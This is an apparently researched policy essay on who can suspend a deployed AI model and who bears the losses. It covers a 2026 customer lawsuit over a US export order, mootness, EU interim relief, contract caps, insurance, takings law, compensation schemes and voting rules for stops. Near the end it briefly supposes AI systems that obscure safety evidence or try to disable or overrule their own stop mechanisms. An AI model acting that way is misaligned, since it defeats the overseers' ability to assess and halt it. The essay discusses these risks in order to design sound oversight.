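The American company Legion LegalTech sued the US government on 23 June 2026 over the export-control order that had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), planned to seek an injunction.

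Anthropic didn't join the case. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* notes that the company instead referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. A developer negotiating with officials has good reasons not to sue them, so a court may never consider whether a suspension was lawful unless customers can sue.

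#### Whether a customer has standing

The order applied only to foreign nationals, so the government could argue that Legion's injury came from Anthropic's decision to withdraw the models from everyone. Legion could answer that this decision was predictable. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found standing based on how other people would predictably react to a government decision. *Hornbeck* also supports Legion's argument, since the boat company's loss came through other parties, the rig operators.

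Customers have fewer rights under the law that the Pentagon used. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the law gives a party notified of an exclusion 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. A hospital that lost a service because of an exclusion would normally receive no notice.

#### Secrecy and limited review

Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies. Legion therefore had to argue that officials had acted outside their legal powers or breached the Constitution. Showing that officials had reasoned badly, as Hornbeck did, wasn't enough. According to Harvard Law Review, one of Legion's arguments was that Fable counted as "informational materials", which the president's emergency economic powers can't restrict.

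Legion also had to challenge an order whose supporting evidence the government had never published. A judge can read classified evidence privately, but no one who understands the model can then point out mistakes in it. Litigation can, however, force the government to disclose evidence. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its supply-chain designation only after suing, and the government eventually filed its entire record on the public docket.

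#### Why the case may never produce an answer

The government withdrew the order on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. That probably made the case moot, meaning the court had no live dispute to decide. The U.S. government (2026) relied on this rule in an unrelated case that summer, arguing that a case is moot once challengers have received "the precise relief" they requested.

Two exceptions might have helped Legion. A defendant usually can't end a case just by stopping the disputed conduct, unless it is clear that the conduct won't recur. Courts may also decide disputes that are too short to litigate in time and likely to affect the same claimant again. The order lasted only 18 days. Legion could argue that another order was possible, citing the export bureau's warning in July that it could still restrict developers' models. The government could reply that Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak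 and that Legion was only guessing about a future order.

If lifting a suspension makes the legal challenge moot, officials can suspend a model for two or three weeks, restore it before a judge rules, and keep the disputed power for next time. Any brief suspension has this result, even if officials don't intend it.

### Challenging a European suspension

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a European Commission decision within about two months. The Commission's request to withdraw a model should qualify, because a provider that ignores it can face a fine. Bringing the action doesn't suspend the withdrawal, however. The provider must apply separately for interim relief and show:

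- a plausible legal case;
- urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment;
- a balance of interests in its favour.

Urgency is often the hardest condition to meet. EU judges seldom treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. Harm to hospitals doesn't make the provider's case urgent, though the judge can consider it when balancing the interests.

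In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of its advertisements. The Court of Justice restored the duty six months later. It accepted that Amazon met the first two conditions for a suspension and might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law on time.

A hospital would struggle to bring its own action, because it would have to show that the Commission's decision concerned it directly and individually. It could instead apply to support the provider's case. If a national authority had ordered the suspension, the hospital might be able to challenge the order in that country's courts.

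### How courts compare with other decision-makers

Judges rely on others for facts about an AI system, but they can order the parties to answer questions. In April the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The answer was that Anthropic can't alter a delivered model but does shape each new version. Judge Lin thought these facts disproved the Pentagon's fear of sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought they justified it, because the military will always need new versions. Outsiders, including trade associations, retired officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians, also sent the court briefs. No procedure ensures that the organisations most dependent on a system will file one.

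Speed depends on whether the claimant seeks urgent relief or a final answer. The table counts days from the start of each case.

| Case | Decision on urgent relief | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Hornbeck* | Injunction after 15 days | New moratorium after 35 days |
| Anthropic in California | Injunction after 17 days | Judgment for Anthropic after 171 days |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Stay refused after 30 days | Judgment for the government after 200 days |
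| *Legion Legaltech* | Government withdrew the order after 7 days | Probably moot |

Two weeks is quick for a court, but much slower than the five hours Anthropic took to comply with the June order. A judge could act within a day by issuing a temporary restraining order, but would have less time to understand the system.

Federal judges are more independent than any other decision-maker considered so far. They have life tenure, lose no revenue when a model is suspended, and don't take the blame for a disaster in the way a regulator does. Their independence is less useful when they defer to the official who ordered the suspension. Suppose an official suspends a model at a 0.2% probability of danger, when society should wait until 2%. A judge who accepts the official's assessment of the risk and of the need to act will leave the mistaken suspension in place.

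Courts also have a good claim to legitimacy, since they hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. But a judge reviewing a suspension usually asks whether the official followed the law, not whether the suspension did more good than harm. A court can therefore strike down a sensible suspension because the official explained it poorly, or uphold a needless one because the statute is broad.

A court can sometimes limit the damage by ruling that a decision was unlawful without cancelling it. Lin cited an earlier case in which an appeals court found legal errors in a decision that allowed a new power plant, but left the decision in force because cancelling it could have caused blackouts. A judge who found that a regulator had wrongly approved a hospital's AI tool could similarly leave the approval in place while the regulator corrected its mistake.

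### Review before or after the stop

A hearing before a suspension can prevent a mistake that later review can't fully repair. The Pentagon assumed in its memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Judge Lin found that the company could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding if officials had shown it their reasons first. Officials may also be less willing to admit an error after they have announced a decision, because they then have a reputation to protect.

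The argument for reviewing a suspension after it takes effect is that the danger may be too urgent to hold a hearing first, as with the 737 MAX. Arguing about a jailbreak in public could also teach attackers how to use it.

How soon the harm could happen therefore matters as much as how likely it is. In the earlier example of a short stop, three days without the model cost $600 million, and the danger, if real, would do $100 billion of harm. Suppose a hearing takes those three days and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Stopping the model before the hearing is then worthwhile only if a real danger has more than a 6% chance of striking before the hearing ends. Officials should therefore have to explain both why they think the model may be dangerous and why they can't wait for a hearing.

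Both courts in the Anthropic cases accepted that an emergency can justify acting before hearing from the company. Lin found no emergency. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency, though the Pentagon had given its own staff 180 days to remove Claude. The court also held that any failure to give Anthropic earlier notice was harmless, because the company had since put its case to Hegseth and he had rejected it. That reasoning gives officials little incentive to hold a hearing first, since they can listen to the company afterward and reach the same conclusion.

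## Who bears the losses of a precautionary suspension

A court that cancels a suspension doesn't repay anyone for the days it lasted. Suppose a developer suspends a model for ten days because it suspects a dangerous fault. A hospital that uses the model to summarise records hires temporary staff and postpones appointments, and the delays harm some patients. The hospital also pays to set up another model and test its summaries. The developer loses ten days of usage fees, and later fees too if the hospital doesn't return.

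Whoever suffers one of these losses bears it unless a contract, an insurance policy or a law shifts it to someone else. The developer loses fees from customers who pay by use, though customers who have promised a minimum spend may have to keep paying. The hospital bears its own staffing and switching costs. An injured patient could sue the hospital, but would have to show that the hospital had prepared or responded carelessly. The patient has no contract with the developer, and would struggle to show that the developer had a duty to keep the model running.

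### Contract terms that leave the loss with customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let it suspend a customer's access, without liability for the consequences, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. This clause covers the withdrawal of June 2026. For other claims, the terms cap Anthropic's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and the cost of a substitute. A hospital that pays $400,000 a year and loses $3 million from a suspension could therefore expect no compensation if the government ordered it. If Anthropic had broken the contract, the hospital could recover at most $400,000, and probably much less.

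The terms cover a voluntary suspension less clearly. Anthropic may suspend access when there is a risk *to* its services, such as a cyberattack, but the clause doesn't mention risks that a model poses to other people. If Anthropic withdrew a model because it might help someone build a weapon, a customer could argue that the clause didn't apply. The customer would probably still recover little, because Anthropic doesn't promise uninterrupted service and the cap would limit any claim.

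OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap, but lifts it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Its force majeure clause excuses failures caused by events beyond a party's reasonable control, including "governmental action", but doesn't excuse payments. A bank that has promised to spend $1 million a year might still owe the money while the model is off. If the bank left without proving a breach by OpenAI, the unpaid part could fall due immediately. The bank could argue that it shouldn't have to pay for something it can't get, and a court might agree. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, lists the same 12-month cap and binding minimum commitments.

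Change-of-law clauses also tend to favour the supplier. Anthropic normally gives 30 days' notice before it changes its terms, but changes that respond to new law take effect immediately. A 2020 version of Google Cloud's terms promised a year's notice before discontinuing a service, except for legal compliance or material security risks. Customers would therefore lose the notice period when they had the least time to prepare.

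Suppliers usually offer service credits for ordinary outages. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* commits Google to keeping its Gemini models available 99.5% of the time each month, or 95% for some models. If availability falls short, the customer gets a credit of 10% to 50% of that month's bill. The hospital in the example spends about $33,000 a month, so a ten-day outage would earn it about $17,000 off future use of the same service. The hospital would have to claim the credit within 30 days and supply its logs.

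Even that payment is doubtful after a suspension. Google excludes errors caused by factors outside its reasonable control, which would probably include a government order. It also counts only errors that its servers report as server errors, so requests it deliberately refused might not count as downtime.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies already ask vendors for a way to stop an AI product. They could also ask the vendor to refund prepaid fees and waive minimum spending requirements during a suspension. This would cost the vendor far less than compensating customers for lost business.

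### What business-interruption insurance covers

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses when it can't operate normally. Traditional policies usually require physical damage, such as a fire. Palanda's *Six Tips for Evaluating and Mitigating AI-Related Business Interruption Risk* identifies this requirement as an obstacle to claims for AI losses. Some traditional policies also cover government orders, but typically only when an authority closes an area because of physical damage nearby. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most US courts rejected closure claims because the virus hadn't damaged property. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court made insurers pay under some policies with broader wording.

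Cyber insurance is more promising, because many policies cover a supplier's outage. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2023) includes optional cover for disruption to computer systems that another company runs for the customer under a written contract. The insurer pays for the customer's lost profit, continuing payroll and operating costs, and extra expenses. A hosted model fits that description if the hospital buys it directly from the developer. If the hospital instead buys a summariser from a software firm that uses the developer's model, its written contract is with that firm, so it would have to show that the summariser itself had stopped working.

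Whether insurance covers a customer's losses depends on the cause of the outage. Ryan Specialty's *Dependent BI* (2026) explains that most policies once paid only after a security failure at the supplier, such as a hack. Some insurers now also cover system failures, including software defects. A developer's deliberate shutdown of its model isn't clearly either kind of failure. Many cyber policies also exclude losses from a government's seizure or confiscation of property. An insurer could argue that this exclusion applies to a shutdown order, and the customer could reply that no property was seized.

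Insurance may cover little of the loss even when a claim is valid. Ryan Specialty reports that waiting periods are typically 8 to 12 hours and that suppliers' outages have separate, lower limits. According to Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026), some insurers reportedly cap payouts for AI losses at about a tenth of the policy's total limit, while others sell cover specifically for AI. With a $5 million policy and a one-tenth cap, the hospital would recover at most $500,000 of its $3 million loss.

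Insurers are cautious about covering these losses because one suspension could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Withdrawing a model affects every hospital that uses it, whereas a fire in one hospital doesn't make a fire in another more likely.

### When the US government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If the army seized a developer's servers to run its own software, it would owe the developer money. But an order to stop a dangerous activity usually doesn't count as a taking. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease that harms apple trees. The Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to pay for the cedars.

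For many regulations that fall between these cases, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with expectations on which the owner based its investment;
- the character of the government's action.

Anthropic would probably have lost a takings claim over the June order, because it was without two models for less than three weeks and kept selling the others. It could argue that no developer expected the government to use export controls in this way, but the government could respond that it was preventing harm, not acquiring anything for itself. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. A developer would have a better case if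 the suspension had no end date and covered its only product.

Customers would have even less chance of compensation. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), a customer lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the customer's contract. A hospital that lost access to a suspended model would face the same objection.

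An unlawful suspension order doesn't guarantee compensation either. Federal law generally bars negligence claims over officials' policy judgements, which would probably include a decision to suspend a model. In 2024 an appeals court did let landlords seek compensation for the pandemic ban on evictions, even though the health agency had probably exceeded its powers. But that ban forced landlords to let people occupy their buildings, and suspending a model involves no comparable occupation of property.

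### Liability of the European Union

Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU must compensate for damage its institutions cause. A claimant must show that the institution broke a rule meant to protect people like the claimant, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss. Where an institution has wide discretion, the breach must be manifest and grave.

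A company can have a withdrawal order annulled and still receive no compensation. In 2000 the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of slimming drugs containing amfepramone. The EU's courts annulled the decision, and the manufacturer Artegodan then claimed about €1.4 million in damages. It lost in 2010 and again on appeal in 2012, because the Commission's breach wasn't serious enough to make it liable. If the Commission wrongly ordered the withdrawal of an AI model, the developer could have similar difficulty recovering its losses, especially if the evidence had been unclear at the time.

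Claims over lawful acts are even less likely to succeed. In *FIAMM* (2008), Italian companies had lost money when the United States taxed their exports in retaliation for the EU's banana rules. The Court of Justice held that EU law had no system of liability for lawful legislation. A decision about one model isn't legislation, so the question remains slightly open. The developer would at least have to show "unusual and special" damage, meaning a loss that went beyond the normal risks of its business and fell on it much more heavily than on others. That may be hard, because regulatory action is a fairly normal risk of selling powerful AI.

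If a national authority ordered the suspension, the claimant would have to sue in that country, usually under its own law.

### If the danger proves unreal

In most of these legal systems, a suspension that proves unnecessary doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation, because courts judge an official by what was known at the time. That is fair to the official, but it leaves the developer and its customers to bear the losses from a measure meant to protect everyone else.

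German police law separates the power to intervene from the question of who bears the loss. If someone reasonably appears to be causing a danger, the police may act against them. If the danger turns out not to exist, that person can claim compensation, provided they weren't responsible for the misleading appearance. A developer that ignored warning signs or hid its test results would not meet that condition.

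Governments also sometimes pay compensation voluntarily. In May 2011 officials in Hamburg wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly *E. coli* outbreak, and demand for vegetables collapsed across Europe. The EU paid growers more than €200 million. Hamburg had issued a warning, not a ban, but the growers lost income much as a developer would if officials suspended a safe model.

Applying such a rule to AI would be expensive because good precautionary decisions produce many false alarms. If officials suspended models at the 2% threshold from the earlier example, 49 out of 50 suspensions would be false alarms, and a fund that paid after each false alarm would pay almost every time.

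### Who paid after earlier stops and failures

| Event | What kind of event it was | Who paid | Who went largely uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX grounding, 2019–20 | Precautionary stop; the fault was real | Boeing set aside about $8.3 billion for airlines | Airline staff who lost work |
| German nuclear phase-out, from 2011 | Precautionary stop; no German accident | The state agreed to pay four operators €2.43 billion | Operators, for most of their lost future profits |
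| British foot-and-mouth cull, 2001 | Precautionary stop around a real outbreak | The state paid farmers about £1.1 billion | Tourism and other rural businesses |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Failure | Insurers covered a minority of losses; lawsuits followed | Most affected businesses |

Boeing compensated airlines for the grounding of the 737 MAX with cash, discounts and other concessions. It had caused the problem and wanted to sell these airlines more aircraft. Southwest's pilots weren't Boeing's customers, and their union sued the company for more than $100 million in lost pay. An AI developer might similarly compensate a few large banks to keep their business while offering thousands of small firms nothing.

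Germany agreed to compensate its nuclear operators in 2021, ten years after it first ordered reactors to shut. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months, then decided to close all German reactors by 2022. In 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the phase-out, but required redress for electricity quotas that operators could no longer use and for some investments they had made after the government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The settlement therefore compensated companies mainly because they had relied on earlier official decisions. No government has promised an AI developer that it can run a model for a fixed number of years.

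During the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, the British government paid farmers the value of the animals it culled, including many from neighbouring farms with no confirmed infection. Such payments give farmers a reason to report disease early. But most of the wider losses fell on other businesses, such as hotels that lost guests, and these had no similar legal right to compensation. An AI compensation scheme modelled on these payments might cover the developer of a suspended model but not the hospitals that relied on it.

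In the CrowdStrike outage, the security company accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion directly, with insurance covering only 10% to 20%. Delta Air Lines said it lost more than $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that its contract capped liability in the single-digit millions, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence could allow a similar claim if a model failed, but it would be much harder to show that a developer was negligent if it suspended a model as a precaution.

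### What the June 2026 withdrawal cost

Nobody appears to have published a measured total for the losses from Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its listing prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's February ban on its products and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. For the June order, the company warned of harm to its reputation.

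The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the effect on Anthropic in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Its central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's coding product ran on models that remained available. The low end of its forecast for Anthropic's stock-market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. These are predictions rather than recorded losses, but they suggest that the order mainly increased the risk of a bad outcome.

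Customers' losses are harder to trace, and they include staff time even if nothing breaks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find every tool that called the models, including those that adopted the newest model automatically. Businesses then had to check whether their own policies, promises to customers and industry rules allowed a substitute.

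Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, called its harm "existential" because its developers in Canada could no longer do their work, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while it was testing them, a loss that is hard to value in money. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that some subscribers who had upgraded for Fable could get partial refunds if they cancelled by 20 June. Such refunds cost much less than compensating a company for two weeks of lost work.

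### How compensation changes the decision to suspend

Changing who bears the cost of a suspension also changes each decision-maker's private threshold for suspending. The table reworks the earlier example, in which the suspension cost $2 billion and the harm was $100 billion. In that example, the developer bore 5% of the harm and half the cost, while the regulator bore half the harm and 5% of the cost.

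| Who pays for the suspension | Developer's threshold | Regulator's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier example | 20% | 0.2% |
| Developer compensates everyone | 40% | 0.2% |
| Deployers bear everything, and still pay their fees | Almost 0% | 0.2% |
| Public fund pays everyone, out of the regulator's budget | Almost 0% | 4% |

If the developer has to compensate its customers for a suspension, the probability of harm above which suspending the model makes financial sense for it doubles to 40%. Suspending the model would cost it $2 billion, but it would bear only $5 billion of the $100 billion harm if it left a dangerous model running. If it were also liable for all of the harm, its threshold would fall to 2%, the same as society's. Legislators who want developers to pay for outages should therefore also make them pay for the damage their models do.

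A developer that loses nothing from a suspension could suspend a model at the slightest alarm. It might even exaggerate a danger to collect public money for suspending an old model that few people still use. Concern for its reputation would restrain it somewhat, but perhaps not enough.

Compensation from the regulator's own budget would discourage needless suspensions. If the regulator had to pay the full $2 billion, it would wait until the danger reached 4%, twice the social threshold. If it paid half, it would act at the social threshold of 2%. The incentive disappears if the money comes from elsewhere in government. In the United States, a central fund pays most court judgments against federal agencies, so the officials who order a suspension may never notice the cost.

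#### The incentive to keep a fallback

Compensation also affects how deployers prepare for a suspension. Suppose a suspension would cost a firm $20 million, but only $5 million if it had a tested fallback. The fallback costs $1 million a year, and the chance of a suspension is 10% each year. The fallback is worth having because it reduces the firm's expected losses by $1.5 million a year, which is more than it costs.

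If someone else repays 60% of the firm's losses, the fallback saves the firm only $0.6 million a year, which is less than the fallback costs. In this example, compensation above a third of the loss removes the firm's financial incentive to keep a fallback. Exit plans like those EU law requires of banks would help, but most deployers have no duty to make them.

Weak fallbacks make the next suspension harder to justify. If a hundred such firms rely on the model, suspending it costs $2 billion without fallbacks and $500 million with them. The social threshold is 2% without fallbacks and 0.5% with them, so a society whose firms lack fallbacks has to tolerate four times as much danger before it suspends the model.

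One solution is to pay each firm a fixed sum based on what a well-prepared firm would lose, in this case $5 million. A firm without a fallback would bear the other $15 million itself, so it would still have a reason to prepare. Another is to make preparation a condition of payment. Since the end of 2024, the US agriculture department has required poultry farms that have had bird flu to pass a biosecurity audit before they can claim compensation for another infection. A compensation scheme for AI suspensions could similarly require a hospital to show that it had rehearsed working without its AI system.

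### Four ways to share the losses

The simplest scheme is to make the developer pay. The developer chose how to build and test the model, and as with Boeing, the prospect of a large bill gives it a reason to find faults before release. But the same prospect discourages it from suspending the model once people depend on it. A law could reduce this problem by lowering what a developer owes when it reports the danger promptly and stops the model itself. A small developer might also go bankrupt before paying anyone.

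Leaving each user to bear its own loss is close to the present arrangement. It needs no claims office and gives businesses the strongest reason to keep a fallback. It works badly for people who can't prepare, such as a patient whose hospital has no other way to read scans. It also gives the developer little reason to keep a suspension short or to spare the users who need the model most.

Compulsory insurance or an industry pool would spread the cost. If a suspension causing $2 billion in losses had a 10% chance of happening each year, the average cost would be $200 million a year, or $20,000 for each of 10,000 business customers before administrative expenses. Insurers could charge less to customers with tested fallbacks. The pool would need access to a lot of money at once, and it could follow the model of the US nuclear industry, where every reactor operator contributes to a shared fund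 if a serious accident exhausts the affected plant's own insurance.

A pool that paid only for outages would have a reason to oppose suspensions, because it would save money whenever a dangerous model stayed on. If it also paid for the harm that models cause, it would have to weigh that harm against the losses from outages, much as society does. But it would be much harder to fund, because it would need to cover $100 billion instead of $2 billion.

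The case for public compensation is strongest when the government orders a suspension for everyone's benefit and the affected businesses did nothing wrong. Compensation could also make developers more willing to report problems, as it does with farmers. But taxpayers could end up covering the commercial risks of some of the world's richest companies. A government could avoid much of this by compensating hospitals and other users but not developers for their lost sales.

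These schemes work better in combination, since they correct different incentives. Businesses could bear the first few days' losses, which would encourage them to maintain fallbacks, and an industry pool could pay for longer outages. The pool could then recover its money from the developer if the model proved faulty, or from the government if officials had ordered the suspension without reasonable grounds. A hospital, for example, would be paid within weeks, even if the developer and the government were still disputing who was liable.

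## Dividing the authority among several decision-makers

Any of the decision-makers considered so far can miss a real danger or suspend a safe system. If several share the authority, the number of errors depends on both how good their judgements are and how the law combines them.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organizing evaluators who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one evaluator accepts it. In a hierarchy, each evaluator in turn must accept it. Sah and Stiglitz show that if the evaluators are equally good in both systems, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. Similarly, letting any one party order an AI system stopped reduces missed stops but increases mistaken ones, and requiring all parties to agree does the opposite.

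### Voting on a stop

Suppose four parties judge each alarm independently. For simplicity, assume a stop is needed when the danger is real and mistaken otherwise. Each party fails to call for a stop in 30% of real dangers and calls for one in 5% of false alarms.

| Votes required | Needed stops missed | False alarms that stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3⁴ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% |
| Two | 0.3⁴ + 4(0.7)(0.3³) = 8.4% | 1 − 0.95⁴ − 4(0.05)(0.95³) = 1.4% |
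| All four | 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% | 0.05⁴ = 1 in 160,000 |

If one vote is enough, a needed stop fails only when all four parties miss the danger. If the rule requires two votes, it also fails when exactly one party calls for a stop. The formula multiplies by four because any of the four parties could be the one that does. If the rule requires all four votes, one party that doubts the danger can keep a dangerous system running.

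Sah and Stiglitz point out that the choice of rule matters only when the evaluators disagree. Suppose one party calls for a stop and the other three don't. This happens with 7.6% of real dangers and 17.1% of false alarms, so a lone call makes the danger less likely than it seemed before anyone voted. At the 2% threshold from the earlier example, one call justifies a stop only if the danger was already at least 4.4% likely. Exactly two calls justify a stop even if the danger was only 0.1% likely beforehand. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) likewise treats the best level of consensus as varying with the circumstances.

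People may also change their behaviour when the rule changes. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, evaluators in a polyarchy demand stronger evidence because nobody will recheck what they accept. A regulator that could stop a model on its own might therefore be more cautious about doing so than one whose orders needed confirmation, which would offset some of the difference between the rules.

### When everyone relies on the developer's evidence

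The four parties are unlikely to be independent, because a regulator, a hospital and a judge may all rely on tests that the developer designed, ran and summarised. Perez found that almost every AI-governance instrument relies on the regulated firm for the knowledge that would justify suspending a system.

Suppose the developer's evidence fails to show a real danger 20% of the time, and all four parties then miss it. The rest of the time, each party has a 12.5% chance of missing the danger. Each party's overall miss rate is still 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But if one vote is enough to suspend the system, the group now misses 20% of needed stops instead of 0.8%. Adding more people who read the same evidence can't bring the figure below 20%.

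Requiring unanimity also gives less protection than it seems to. If all four parties believe the same misleading log in 4% of false alarms, they will stop a safe system in at least 4% of false alarms, rather than the one in 160,000 expected if their errors were independent.

Giving one party its own evidence helps much more. If a regulator ran separate tests that missed 30% of real dangers, independently of those the developer's evidence missed, the one-vote rule would miss only 6% of needed stops.

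Aviation has more of this independence. Perez explains that airlines don't build their aircraft but can challenge the manufacturer because they employ engineers and monitor flight data. Independent accident investigators provide a further check. Hospitals and banks can't inspect a model in the same way. The developer's own evidence may also become less reliable. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and be able to obscure evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence for such analyses, which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can obscure the evidence.

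### Comparing the decision-makers

The ratings below are judgements, and some of them rest on only one or two cases.

| | Information | Speed | Conflict of interest | Reach | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good: it has the tests and logs, but knows little about users' fallbacks | Hours: it runs the servers | High: it loses sales and may pay for little of the harm | Wide: all hosted copies, but not downloaded ones | Weak: users have no independent appeal |
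| Deployer | Mixed: it sees local errors but can't inspect the model | Hours with a fallback, months without | Mixed: its own patients may suffer, but rivals may take its business | Narrow: its own use | Strong for its own use: it can choose its tools |
| Sectoral regulator | Good within its industry: firms report to it, but it can miss wider patterns | Days with emergency powers, sometimes years without | Moderate: it fears blame and may have approved the product | Narrow: it rarely has power over the model | Strong: it usually has a statute, and courts can review it |
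| European Commission and national authorities | Potentially good: they can demand access, but need more specialists | Untested: days in an emergency, months in a dispute | Moderate: they may fear blame or trade retaliation | The EU market | Strong: they must give reasons, and courts can review them |
| Government using emergency powers | Uneven: it has intelligence but few AI testers | Hours: it can act before a hearing | High: it fears blame and may have a grudge | Wide if the developer is domestic | Varies: the June order came without published evidence |
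| Court | Second-hand: the parties supply it | About two weeks for an injunction | Low: judges gain little either way | Limited: it depends on who sues and for what | Strong: it hears both sides and allows appeals |

Only the developer and its home government can stop a model everywhere within hours, and both have serious conflicts of interest. Courts are more independent but slower, and they can act only when somebody brings a case. This is the main reason to divide a suspension into stages, with different parties responsible for starting, extending and ending it.

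### Ways to combine them

An official could suspend a model for a few days on thin evidence, but a more accountable body would then have to confirm the order. Rasser proposes a US agency that could begin a 72-hour emergency review of an acute threat and then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to obtain independent validation and publish or file a written determination within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

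This arrangement makes false alarms much cheaper. Suspending the model discussed earlier costs $200 million a day. If any of the four independent parties could suspend it for thirty days, false alarms would cost an average of $1.1 billion. If they could suspend it for only three days, and a second body wrongly extended 5% of those stops to thirty days, the average would fall to about $160 million. But if the second body also wrongly restored a dangerous model in 10% of cases, the rate of missed stops would rise far above the four parties' original 0.8%.

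Rasser argues that an agency could review a powerful model in 72 hours because it would be checking a specific claim against earlier test results rather than evaluating the model from scratch. That would work better for a reported jailbreak than for a model that had begun to omit the word "not" for unknown reasons. It would also require more staff. Rasser puts the existing US testing centre, CAISI, at roughly 30 people and cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

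Another option is to make a system easy to stop but harder to restart. This guards against a developer restoring a profitable model before fixing it. However, if all four parties had to approve the restart, and each independently objected to 5% of safe systems, at least one would block 18.5% of them. Staff might also hesitate to stop the hospital's system if they knew that a false alarm would keep it off for months. One solution is to match the restart conditions to what investigators find, so that the system can restart quickly after a false alarm but needs a tested repair after a confirmed fault.

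If a suspension expires automatically, it can't continue just because officials have forgotten it or don't want to admit a mistake. Perez would allow renewal only if officials showed again that the suspension was necessary. A developer could exploit the deadline by withholding evidence until the order ran out, so the law should extend the deadline when the developer causes the delay. Officials could also get around the deadline by issuing one short order after another. That would be harder if only a court could extend a suspension beyond a fixed total length.

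Requiring reasons and offering prompt review protects against arbitrary or vindictive orders. Officials can still avoid scrutiny by citing secret evidence, and judges may defer to them. Rasser therefore wants the agency to publish unclassified findings, alongside safeguards such as fixed, staggered terms for its leaders and public funding instead of industry fees. These measures don't prevent an honest mistake in the first hours, when the written reasons may be only a paragraph long.

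The law could also separate the people who establish the facts from those who give the orders. An official who has publicly called a model dangerous has a reason to interpret new evidence that way, while an investigator with no power to suspend it has less of a position to defend. Rasser warns that the government will resort to unsuitable laws if no one can act on an evaluator's findings, and that orders may have no sound factual basis without a credible evaluator. Perez notes another weakness in the EU, where the experts on the scientific panel can't compel access to a model themselves. Separation works only if the investigators can get evidence and the official has to respond to them.

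### Preparing all the sites for a stop

These designs assume that somebody can carry out the order. Perez would require everyone who controls one of the sites described earlier, such as the model, the agent's program or the server, to remain able to stop it and to do so when ordered. The equipment would have to check that the order was genuine and work independently of the agent, so that the agent could not overrule or disable it.

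Perez also wants emergency legislation covering cloud companies, model-hosting services and companies that run the gateways carrying agents' requests to their tools. The agency overseeing an AI system could order these firms to interrupt specified activity to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would include reasons, expire after a short period, limit disruption to other customers and name who could certify that the activity was safe to resume.

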